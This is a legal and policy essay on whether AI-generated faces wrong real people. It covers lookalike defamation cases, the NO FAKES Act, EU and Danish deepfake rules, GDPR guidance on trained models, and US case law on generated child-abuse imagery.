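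The dissent has a point. Novelists know that their novels are false, so once readers identify a character with somebody, the fictional parts can look like deliberate lies. The lesson for pictures is that people can recognise someone from the surroundings. A generated face that only roughly resembles a neighbour may become identifiable if the picture puts it outside her bakery, under a sign with her name on it.

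English courts have considered accidental matches. In 1908 a newspaper printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden from Peckham called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said its writer had made him up. A barrister named Thomas Artemus Jones, who was neither a churchwarden nor from Peckham, sued because people who knew him thought the sketch was about him. He won £1,750, and in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) the House of Lords upheld the award, holding that the newspaper's lack of intention was no defence.

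In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a High Court judge declined to extend that rule to faces. An advertisement for a pornographic website in a Sunday newspaper had used a photograph of a model who happened to look very much like Mrs O'Shea. The judge accepted that people who knew her could reasonably have taken the model for her. But a publisher can't check every photograph against everybody who might resemble the person in it, and he held that liability without fault would place an unjustified burden on free expression. A generated face raises the same difficulty, except that no model exists to confirm that the picture is of her.

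### The NO FAKES Act

Eight American states have laws on AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness, according to Byte Back, a law-firm blog. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 4591), would add a federal right to authorise such replicas. It defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as an individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition also requires either that the individual did not actually appear in the picture, or that they did but its fundamental character has been materially changed.

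The Autumn brothers would not meet this definition because they aren't realistic, and Lacey Jonas would not because she isn't identifiable as a particular person. A photorealistic oil painting would normally not meet it either, because a computer didn't generate it. Two pictures that look the same could therefore differ in status because of how they were made, which doesn't follow from either the equal-treatment view or the finished-picture view. A painter could still face a state publicity claim, as Saderup did.

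The right covers making a replica available to the public without permission, so someone who generates a picture of a neighbour and shows it to nobody would not be liable. A person who publishes one would owe $5,000 for each work, and most companies would owe $25,000, or the actual damages plus any further profits from the replica if that is more. But the injured person must also prove that the publisher knew the picture was an unauthorised digital replica or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform that hosts users' uploads would normally be liable only after receiving a formal notice.

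Toolmakers can also be liable, but only for products that are primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals", have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. Companies that supply other tools are not liable for the replicas their users publish. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 has a similar rule for tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce an identifiable person's likeness without consent.

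The Senate bill does not give people a right to keep their photographs out of a training set. It would protect a woman whose snapshot helped train a general model only if someone published a picture in which people could readily identify her, or distributed a tool designed to generate her likeness.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports.

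### The European Union and Denmark

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the wider category of "deep fake", which it defines as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing picture of a real bridge on fire would qualify. The Act's requirements are milder, since whoever uses an AI system to make a deep fake generally has to disclose that it is artificial but doesn't need permission under the Act from anyone the picture resembles. The duties are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work.

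The more natural reading of "resembles existing persons" is that the face must resemble some person who exists, though one could read the phrase broadly enough to cover every realistic human face. Even on the narrower reading, an accidental lookalike may count, because the definition doesn't mention how the resemblance came about. This breadth does less harm in a labelling rule than it would in a rule requiring consent, because a label saying that a picture is artificial is accurate whether or not the face belongs to somebody.

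A Danish bill would add a new section 73a to the country's Copyright Act. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) describes the section as protecting people against the sharing, without their consent, of realistic, digitally generated imitations of their physical traits. An earlier draft covered foreigners as well as Danes. It also gave performers a separate right over imitations of their artistic performances, lasting 50 years after the performer's death, according to *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025).

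Many web pages describe this as a law that Denmark has already passed, probably because the planned starting date kept moving. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the expected date for the right to take effect, while EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, gave July. It was still a draft on 1 June, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The government introduced the bill in parliament only on 8 October 2026, and The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that day that it still needed approval. In December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) referred to the country's "new deepfake regime", but that phrase isn't evidence that parliament had voted on the bill.

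Denmark's proposal is mainly a way to get pictures taken down. Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* says that under the political agreement behind the proposal, people who shared an imitation would not face fines or prison, though they might owe compensation under ordinary Danish law. Authorities could fine platforms that failed to remove an imitation. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledged that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a picture removed there could remain visible in other countries.

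Some critics accept the Danish bill's aim but think copyright law is the wrong place for it. The law professor Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework, and the culture minister was asked to respond to him in a question published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. Copyright traditionally encourages people to share creative work through licences and payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. According to Verfassungsblog, European countries have usually protected faces and voices through personality rights, which a person can't transfer. The choice between copyright and personality rights could matter to a young actor under pressure to sign away her likeness, but it makes little difference to whether an invented face counts as hers.

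The word "imitation" may help with that question because it suggests that somebody or something copied the person, while "resembles" in the AI Act doesn't. A Danish court might therefore decide that a coincidental lookalike isn't an imitation, although it would then have to decide whether a generator trained on her photographs had imitated her.

### How often an invented face matches someone

Suppose face-comparison software wrongly declares two different people to be the same person once in every million comparisons. If someone compared one invented face with everyone alive, the expected number of false matches would be the error rate multiplied by the population:

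0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

If the comparisons are independent and each has error rate f, the chance of at least one match in a group of N people is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Group | Number of people | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Faces one viewer knows | 5,000 | 0.005 | about 1 in 200 |
| A large city | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
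| Everyone alive | 8,000,000,000 | 8,000 | practically certain |

An invented face is therefore almost sure to look like somebody but very unlikely to look like anyone famous. Companies make a lot of pictures, though, and a service that produced 10 million faces would produce about 10,000 that matched one of the 1,000 celebrities.

Real rates differ from this for several reasons. An error rate averaged over random pairs includes many easy comparisons, such as a young woman with an old man. Suppose nearly all false matches for a given face come from the 1 percent of people closest to it in age, sex and ancestry. The rate within that group would be one in 10,000. The group has 80 million members, so there would still be about 8,000 matches. But celebrities aren't a random sample of humanity. If 300 of the 1,000 celebrities belonged to the group, the expected number of celebrity matches would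 rise from 0.001 to 0.03, or about one picture in 33.

Generated faces are also not a random sample. A film star who appears thousands of times in the training set may turn up in the output more often than chance predicts, and the resemblance is then not really an accident. Models that tend to produce typical faces will also match more people than models that tend to produce unusual ones. A typical face might have 100,000 lookalikes and a very unusual one none, so 8,000 would be a poor estimate for either.

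Software and people judge likeness differently. Software gives each comparison a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be to count as a match, so a match rate of one in a million depends partly on that choice. People are good at recognising faces they know well but surprisingly bad at telling strangers apart, and they also use hair, clothes and setting. A mother might see at once that a picture isn't her daughter, while a colleague who has met the daughter twice might be sure that it is.

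If resemblance were enough for liability, roughly 8,000 strangers could each forbid the use of one invented face. A photographer who hired a model would have the same problem, since the model has lookalikes too. The Senate bill's requirement that an individual be readily identifiable probably removes most of these claims, because few people who see the face on a poster will know any of the 8,000. The knowledge requirement protects a publisher who did not know that the face resembled a real person.

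The publisher can no longer claim that ignorance once one of the lookalikes writes to complain. If he takes the picture down promptly, he is normally not liable. If he wants to keep it up, he can rely on a limit the committee added to the bill. Nobody is liable for publishing a replica whose resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental", provided that the person has not achieved public recognition or that their likeness has no commercial value. A well-known actress whose face sells perfume could therefore have the picture removed even if the likeness were accidental, but a dental nurse could not.

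This may seem unfair to the nurse, but a publisher can check a face against a thousand celebrities and can't check it against everyone alive. Coincidence is also less believable when the person appears in thousands of training photographs. Still, the nurse may be hurt as much as a celebrity would be, particularly if the picture advertises a treatment for an embarrassing illness and her patients see it.

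The word "purely" could be hard to apply. Suppose the nurse finds that the training set included two of her holiday photographs. Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that with a large training set the generator would often have produced nearly the same face without them, which supports calling the resemblance coincidental. But other experiments found that models trained on too few pictures tend to produce faces resembling those in their training set, and a publisher who only typed a request cannot test which happened. The bill does not specify who must prove coincidence, though courts would probably expect the publisher to do so, since the publisher benefits. Under the bill, a disclaimer is not evidence, so a notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental won't help.

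### From a model of millions to a model of one person

Suppose a user asks a general model, trained on pictures of millions of people, for a woman of about thirty at a window. The user has nobody in mind, the result probably identifies nobody, and any match with a real person is likely to be accidental. A narrower request increases the risk of depicting a real person, even if it contains no name. Someone who asks for the red-haired mayor of a particular small town has described one person, whether or not the model can reproduce her appearance.

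If the user types a famous name, a general model may produce a recognisable face, as Stable Diffusion did with Barack Obama. The user knows whom the picture is meant to show and can be liable for publishing it, unless an exception applies. The company behind the model is protected if the model has many other uses and nobody markets it for making unauthorised replicas. OpenAI, which supplies image generators, is among the companies that endorse the Senate bill. A user who uploads a neighbour's photograph can also produce a recognisable face, even though the neighbour isn't famous.

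The opposite case is a model that someone has adjusted to produce a single person, such as Steyerl. If a user asks for a woman at a window without naming anyone, the model will probably show Steyerl. Unlike a general model's training history, this model's history ties nearly every face it generates to her. The training-source view is most convincing here because its claim about everyone in the adjustment set is now a claim about one person.

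Under the Senate bill, distributing such a model without her permission is itself a wrong, so she could act before anyone published a picture. This goes only slightly beyond the finished-picture view, because the objection to the model is still that it exists to make recognisable pictures of her. If it produced a face that nobody would take for hers, that would not be her likeness.

Cases in the middle of the scale are harder. A studio might fine-tune a model on photographs of ten actors and use it to invent an eleventh. If viewers recognise one of the ten, that actor has a claim over the picture. If they recognise none, the picture isn't a replica of anybody, although each of the ten contributed far more to it than any one person in a collection of millions contributes to a typical picture. The studio might also escape liability for the tool if it designed the model to invent people rather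 than reproduce the ten. A contract covering the use of their photographs would protect the actors better.

### Free-speech objections

Cruz objected in September that the bill might apply to AI-generated pictures and videos like those President Trump shares, or to satire from sites like *The Onion*. EFF told the committee in June that the bill would make it easier to suppress "commentary, satire and other lawful speech", according to Complete Music Update (2026). The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, biography, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for fleeting or negligible uses. These exceptions don't cover sexually explicit replicas. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's co-sponsor, told the committee that these concerns had been dealt with before the vote, according to CyberScoop, though members of both parties still wanted changes.

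The exceptions are broad, but some are vague. Satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and cartoonists may not want a judge to decide whether their work qualifies. The documentary exception doesn't apply if the replica creates a false impression that the recording or picture is authentic. The satire exception has no such condition, which is sensible because a good spoof often looks authentic at first. Denmark's bill, by contrast, would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

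The more serious problem is that platforms, not courts, will make most of the decisions. A platform that receives a valid notice must remove the picture as soon as practicable to keep its protection from liability. The poster can send a counter-notice, and the platform may restore the picture after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues. But the complainant can sign the notice electronically, while the counter-notice needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary and the poster's agreement to answer a lawsuit in federal court. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to give up anonymity to have a picture restored.

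Supporters can reply that the counter-notice procedure is a recent concession to free speech, and that people who send knowingly false notices would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as sending a knowingly false notice. That should discourage a politician's office from sending notices about obvious parodies. It will do less to prevent honest mistakes, which accidental lookalikes make likely. A woman who sees what looks like her face in an advertisement will sincerely believe that someone copied her, and a moderator comparing two photographs may well agree.

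The bill allows a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a picture was not a replica to pay only actual damages. This gives the platform some reason to leave a doubtful picture up, but removing it is still cheaper and safer. Critics in the letter quoted by CyberScoop asked Congress to examine whether existing laws already deal with the real harms and to fill only the gaps. Byte Back would answer that state laws differ so much that the same advertisement can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. That is a good reason for a single national rule, but it doesn't justify making a picture harder to restore than to remove. Congress could fix that by accepting the same kind of signature from both sides.

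## Whether a picture of nobody can still wrong real people

Suppose a woman learns that a developer trained an image generator on her holiday photographs without asking. Someone then shows her the generated picture of the woman at the window, who looks nothing like her. On the finished-picture view, she has no claim over that picture. She may still object that the developer should not have used her photographs without permission, and that it now makes money from pictures it couldn't have produced without photographs like hers.

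### Two separate wrongs

Using someone's photograph without permission is a different wrong from making a picture of her, and either can happen without the other. A painter can make a humiliating picture of a neighbour from memory, without using a photograph, and a developer can train a model on her photographs without ever producing a picture that anyone would take for her.

It is harder to say whether the wrong of using her photographs extends to every picture the model produces. A doctor who reads a patient's file without permission, for example, wrongs that patient. If the doctor learns from the file to recognise a rare disease and later diagnoses it in somebody else, that doesn't wrong the first patient again, even though the diagnosis depends partly on the file.

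The later diagnoses would be more troubling if the doctor kept a copy of the file in an unlocked drawer, where anyone who came in for a diagnosis could read it. They would also be more troubling if the hospital rewarded such diagnoses so well that other doctors started reading files too. European data protection law mostly addresses a problem like the first, whether a model still reveals information about people. American law on child sexual abuse material addresses the harm to children when someone makes the material, and whether a market for it leads to more of that harm.

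### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as an ordinary photograph of someone, but not anonymous information. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions to national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that some models trained on personal data may be anonymous and others aren't.

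The Board reasons that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's numbers even when the model contains no separate record of anyone. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about any person in the training set, or obtain it by using the model, deliberately or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

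This test may be hard for image generators to pass, because a single memorised portrait, such as the one of Anne Graham Lotz, might be enough to fail it. The Board says a developer's documentation should ideally include the ratio of training data to model size. It also suggests testing whether an outsider can tell that a particular item was in the training set. Researchers have sometimes been able to do this with pictures the model never reproduced. A model that resists known attacks could still be vulnerable to others.

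Some models fail by design, such as the Board's example of a model adjusted on recordings of one person's voice to mimic that voice. A model adjusted to produce Steyerl's face would presumably fail for the same reason.

The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even one trained unlawfully, as long as running it involves no other personal data. The Board says the unlawful training shouldn't then affect the later operation. If personal data remain in the model, authorities have to decide case by case whether the original breach makes later use unlawful. A second company that deploys such a model should check where it came from, including whether the data came from a leak and whether a court or authority has already found a breach.

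The woman with the holiday photographs therefore has a continuing complaint if the model can still reveal something about her. Otherwise her complaint is about the training, and it can still be serious. Authorities may fine the developer or, if proportionate, order it to erase the training set or even the model. Erasing the model would prevent all its future pictures, including pictures of nobody, but because the erasure would be a remedy for the training, it wouldn't imply that each of those pictures would have wronged her.

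The finished-picture view is compatible with this only if its defenders limit it to claims about pictures. An authority can't use it to decide whether a developer may keep a model. If a model can reproduce the Lotz portrait, the GDPR may also apply to that model even when a user asks it for a woman at a window, because the Board's test covers what people can get out of the model and not only what one user got.

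The Opinion leaves a lot to judgment. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the lawyer Nils Lölfing counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it, and he expects national authorities to diverge.

### Later European guidance

The Board adopted two relevant drafts on 7 July 2026. Under the first, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is personal if it relates to a person, through its content, purpose or effect, and if someone can identify that person. The result can differ between holders of the same information. If a generator produces a near-copy of a stranger's photograph, the developer may be able to look up the original and find her name, while a user may have no realistic way of identifying her. The picture could then be personal data for the developer and anonymous for the user.

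The draft relies on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation had to tell people who would receive their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify them, because the duty applied when the organisation collected the data, and at that point the data were personal. The ruling concerned data collected directly from people, so it doesn't automatically cover photographs taken from the web. But it supports treating the two wrongs separately, since an organisation's duties to people when it collects their data need not depend on whether anyone can recognise them later.

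The consultation on this draft was due to close on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final version may differ.

The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges that companies often collect data from websites without people's knowledge. That alone doesn't make the practice unlawful. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the Board considers a company's legitimate interests the most likely legal basis and effectively rules out consent. A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to show that it needs the data and that people's interests and rights don't outweigh its own. People's reasonable expectations are relevant to that balance, so a woman who posted her photographs publicly may have a weaker case than one who shared them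 only with friends.

People can object to this use of their data, but an objection may come too late. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes the Board's admission that it is currently hard to make a model unlearn what it has learned. Removing one woman's photographs from a large training set would often hardly change the model's pictures, but that doesn't make using them acceptable. Officials who cast a woman's vote for her wrong her, even though one vote rarely changes an election's result.

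### *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

American law on child sexual abuse material gives the best legal support for the idea that a picture's origin matters. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexual material made with real children, even if it isn't obscene. In American law, material is obscene, roughly, if it is patently offensive, appeals to a shameful interest in sex and lacks serious value. The Court reasoned that producing the material abuses the children, circulating it adds to the harm, and selling it gives people a motive to produce more.

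In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-made images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Pfefferkorn explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) that the Court held the reason for banning material made with real children didn't apply to images made without them. The Court wrote that such an image "records no crime" and "creates no victims by its production".

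The government had also argued that offenders could use artificial images to groom children, and that such images might encourage abuse. The Court answered that the government can't ban speech merely because it might lead someone to commit a crime later. The government claimed that artificial images sustained the market for real ones, but the Court found this implausible because few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children if the two were interchangeable. Finally, the government said that realistic fakes made it harder to prove that other images were real. The Court held that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

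The Court treated pictures made by altering innocent photographs of real children separately. It didn't rule on the ban on these pictures, because nobody in the case had challenged it, but it observed that they "implicate the interests of real children". Pfefferkorn reports that most federal appeals courts to consider such pictures since have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect them, because they harm the reputation, feelings and privacy of the child they show. The Eighth Circuit holds that the First Amendment does cover them if nobody abused a child to make them, but it still rejected one defendant's challenge to a distribution charge because of the harm to the child in that case.

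The federal definition that covers altered pictures requires that someone used the child's image to make the picture and that people can recognise the child in it. A picture doesn't meet that definition if a child's photograph contributed to it but nobody can recognise the child, or if it resembles a child only by accident.

Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, distinguishes photographs, which record events, from deepfakes, which only depict them. A reason for regulating records doesn't necessarily justify regulating depictions. Sobel supports laws against pornographic deepfakes because they can hurt the person shown even if nobody believes they are real. But he thinks courts sometimes avoid the free-speech problem by treating invented scenes as records. A generated picture of nobody doesn't record an event in anyone's life or depict anyone, so no particular person has a claim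 over it on either ground.

*Ferber* is still a problem for the finished-picture view. Two images could look exactly alike but differ in legal status because someone abused a child to make one of them. A photograph that hid the child's face would still be a record of the crime. Defenders of the view therefore have to accept an exception for pictures whose production seriously harmed someone, and explain why that exception doesn't normally cover training a model on a person's photographs.

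### *United States v. Anderegg*

In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied these rules to AI-generated images. The defendant, Steven Anderegg, faced four charges in Wisconsin, for producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and for transferring obscene material to a minor under sixteen. The main statute, which Congress passed in 2003 after the government lost *Free Speech Coalition*, covers obscene images whether or not the minor in them exists.

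The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 1990, the Supreme Court made an exception for material showing real children, to protect the victims and reduce demand. The Seventh Circuit held that this exception didn't directly apply, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's other arguments in 2002. The judges had misgivings about following a decision that predates modern image generators, but said they were "not free to redraw" the lines.

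The holding is narrow. The other three charges remain, and the government told the court that it would rely only on home possession to prove the fourth. *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an article on the trial court's decision, points out that the judge refused to extend *Stanley* to production. Someone who generates obscene images at home and never shares them could therefore have a right to keep them and still face prosecution for making them.

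The government also conceded that the images don't depict an actual child and can't "be linked to an actual child", according to the opinion as reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). This makes the case a weak test of the training-source view. A prosecutor who held that view might have argued that the training set linked the images to real children, even though nobody could recognise a child in them. The government never made that argument, so the Seventh Circuit didn't reject it.

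### Abuse material in training sets

Judge Lee, who wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion, raised training sets in a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined. Lee cited a finding that a major training set for image generators contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. If so, Lee wrote, the market for generated images might affect demand for the real material on which models can train. That would revive the concern about demand that led the Supreme Court to allow bans on possessing real material. But Lee said the record didn't contain enough to decide the matter, and asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case.

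In 2024, Pfefferkorn had already argued more directly that generating new abuse images arguably creates victims if the model's training data included real ones, because copying and circulating the old images harms the children in them again. Pfefferkorn concludes that the government could probably ban such output even when it shows no identifiable child. This comes close to the training-source view, since a picture's legal status would depend on the model's training data.

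The child-protection group PACT puts the objection more broadly. Its statement on the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, says that such material is "not created in a vacuum" because the technology depends on the images from which it learned. That is equally true of the picture of the woman at the window, so it can't by itself explain why generated abuse images should lose protection.

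One reply to Pfefferkorn is that an image's presence in a training set doesn't show that a particular output depended on it. Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that outputs often depend very little on any one picture. In 2002 the Supreme Court reasoned that real material could be banned because it had a "proximate link" to the crime from which it came. A prosecutor who could show only that a training set contained illegal images would have trouble proving such a link for a particular output.

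The reply has limits because some outputs may depend heavily on a few training pictures, so a court would need evidence about the particular model. If someone had deliberately trained a model on abuse material, it would be much easier to prove that its outputs depend on that material. The reply also doesn't excuse whoever copied the illegal images into the training set, because that copying may harm the children in them even if no output depends on their images.

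The reply doesn't answer Lee's point about demand either, because that point doesn't depend on where any one picture came from. People who boycott a clothing brand over its factories object that buying any of its shirts supports the practice, no matter who sewed that particular shirt. In the same way, generated images could increase demand for real abuse material even if no single image depended on any of it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the government offered no evidence on it in *Anderegg*. If they do, a ban on training with such material would address the problem more directly than a rule about outputs, though it might be harder to enforce.

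*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count for possessing fake AI-generated* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes the case as likely to reach the Supreme Court. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court couldn't have imagined AI-generated material on this scale, and that its reasoning at least needs reconsidering. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a rehearing or a petition for Supreme Court review.

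Even a ruling that abuse material in a training set removes protection from the output would do little for the woman with the holiday photographs. Such a ruling would rest on the training images being records of crimes against children, whose circulation harms those children again, while her photographs only record a holiday. If a developer used them without permission, she may be entitled to have them deleted, and perhaps to compensation, but she would need another reason to object to a picture of somebody else at a window.
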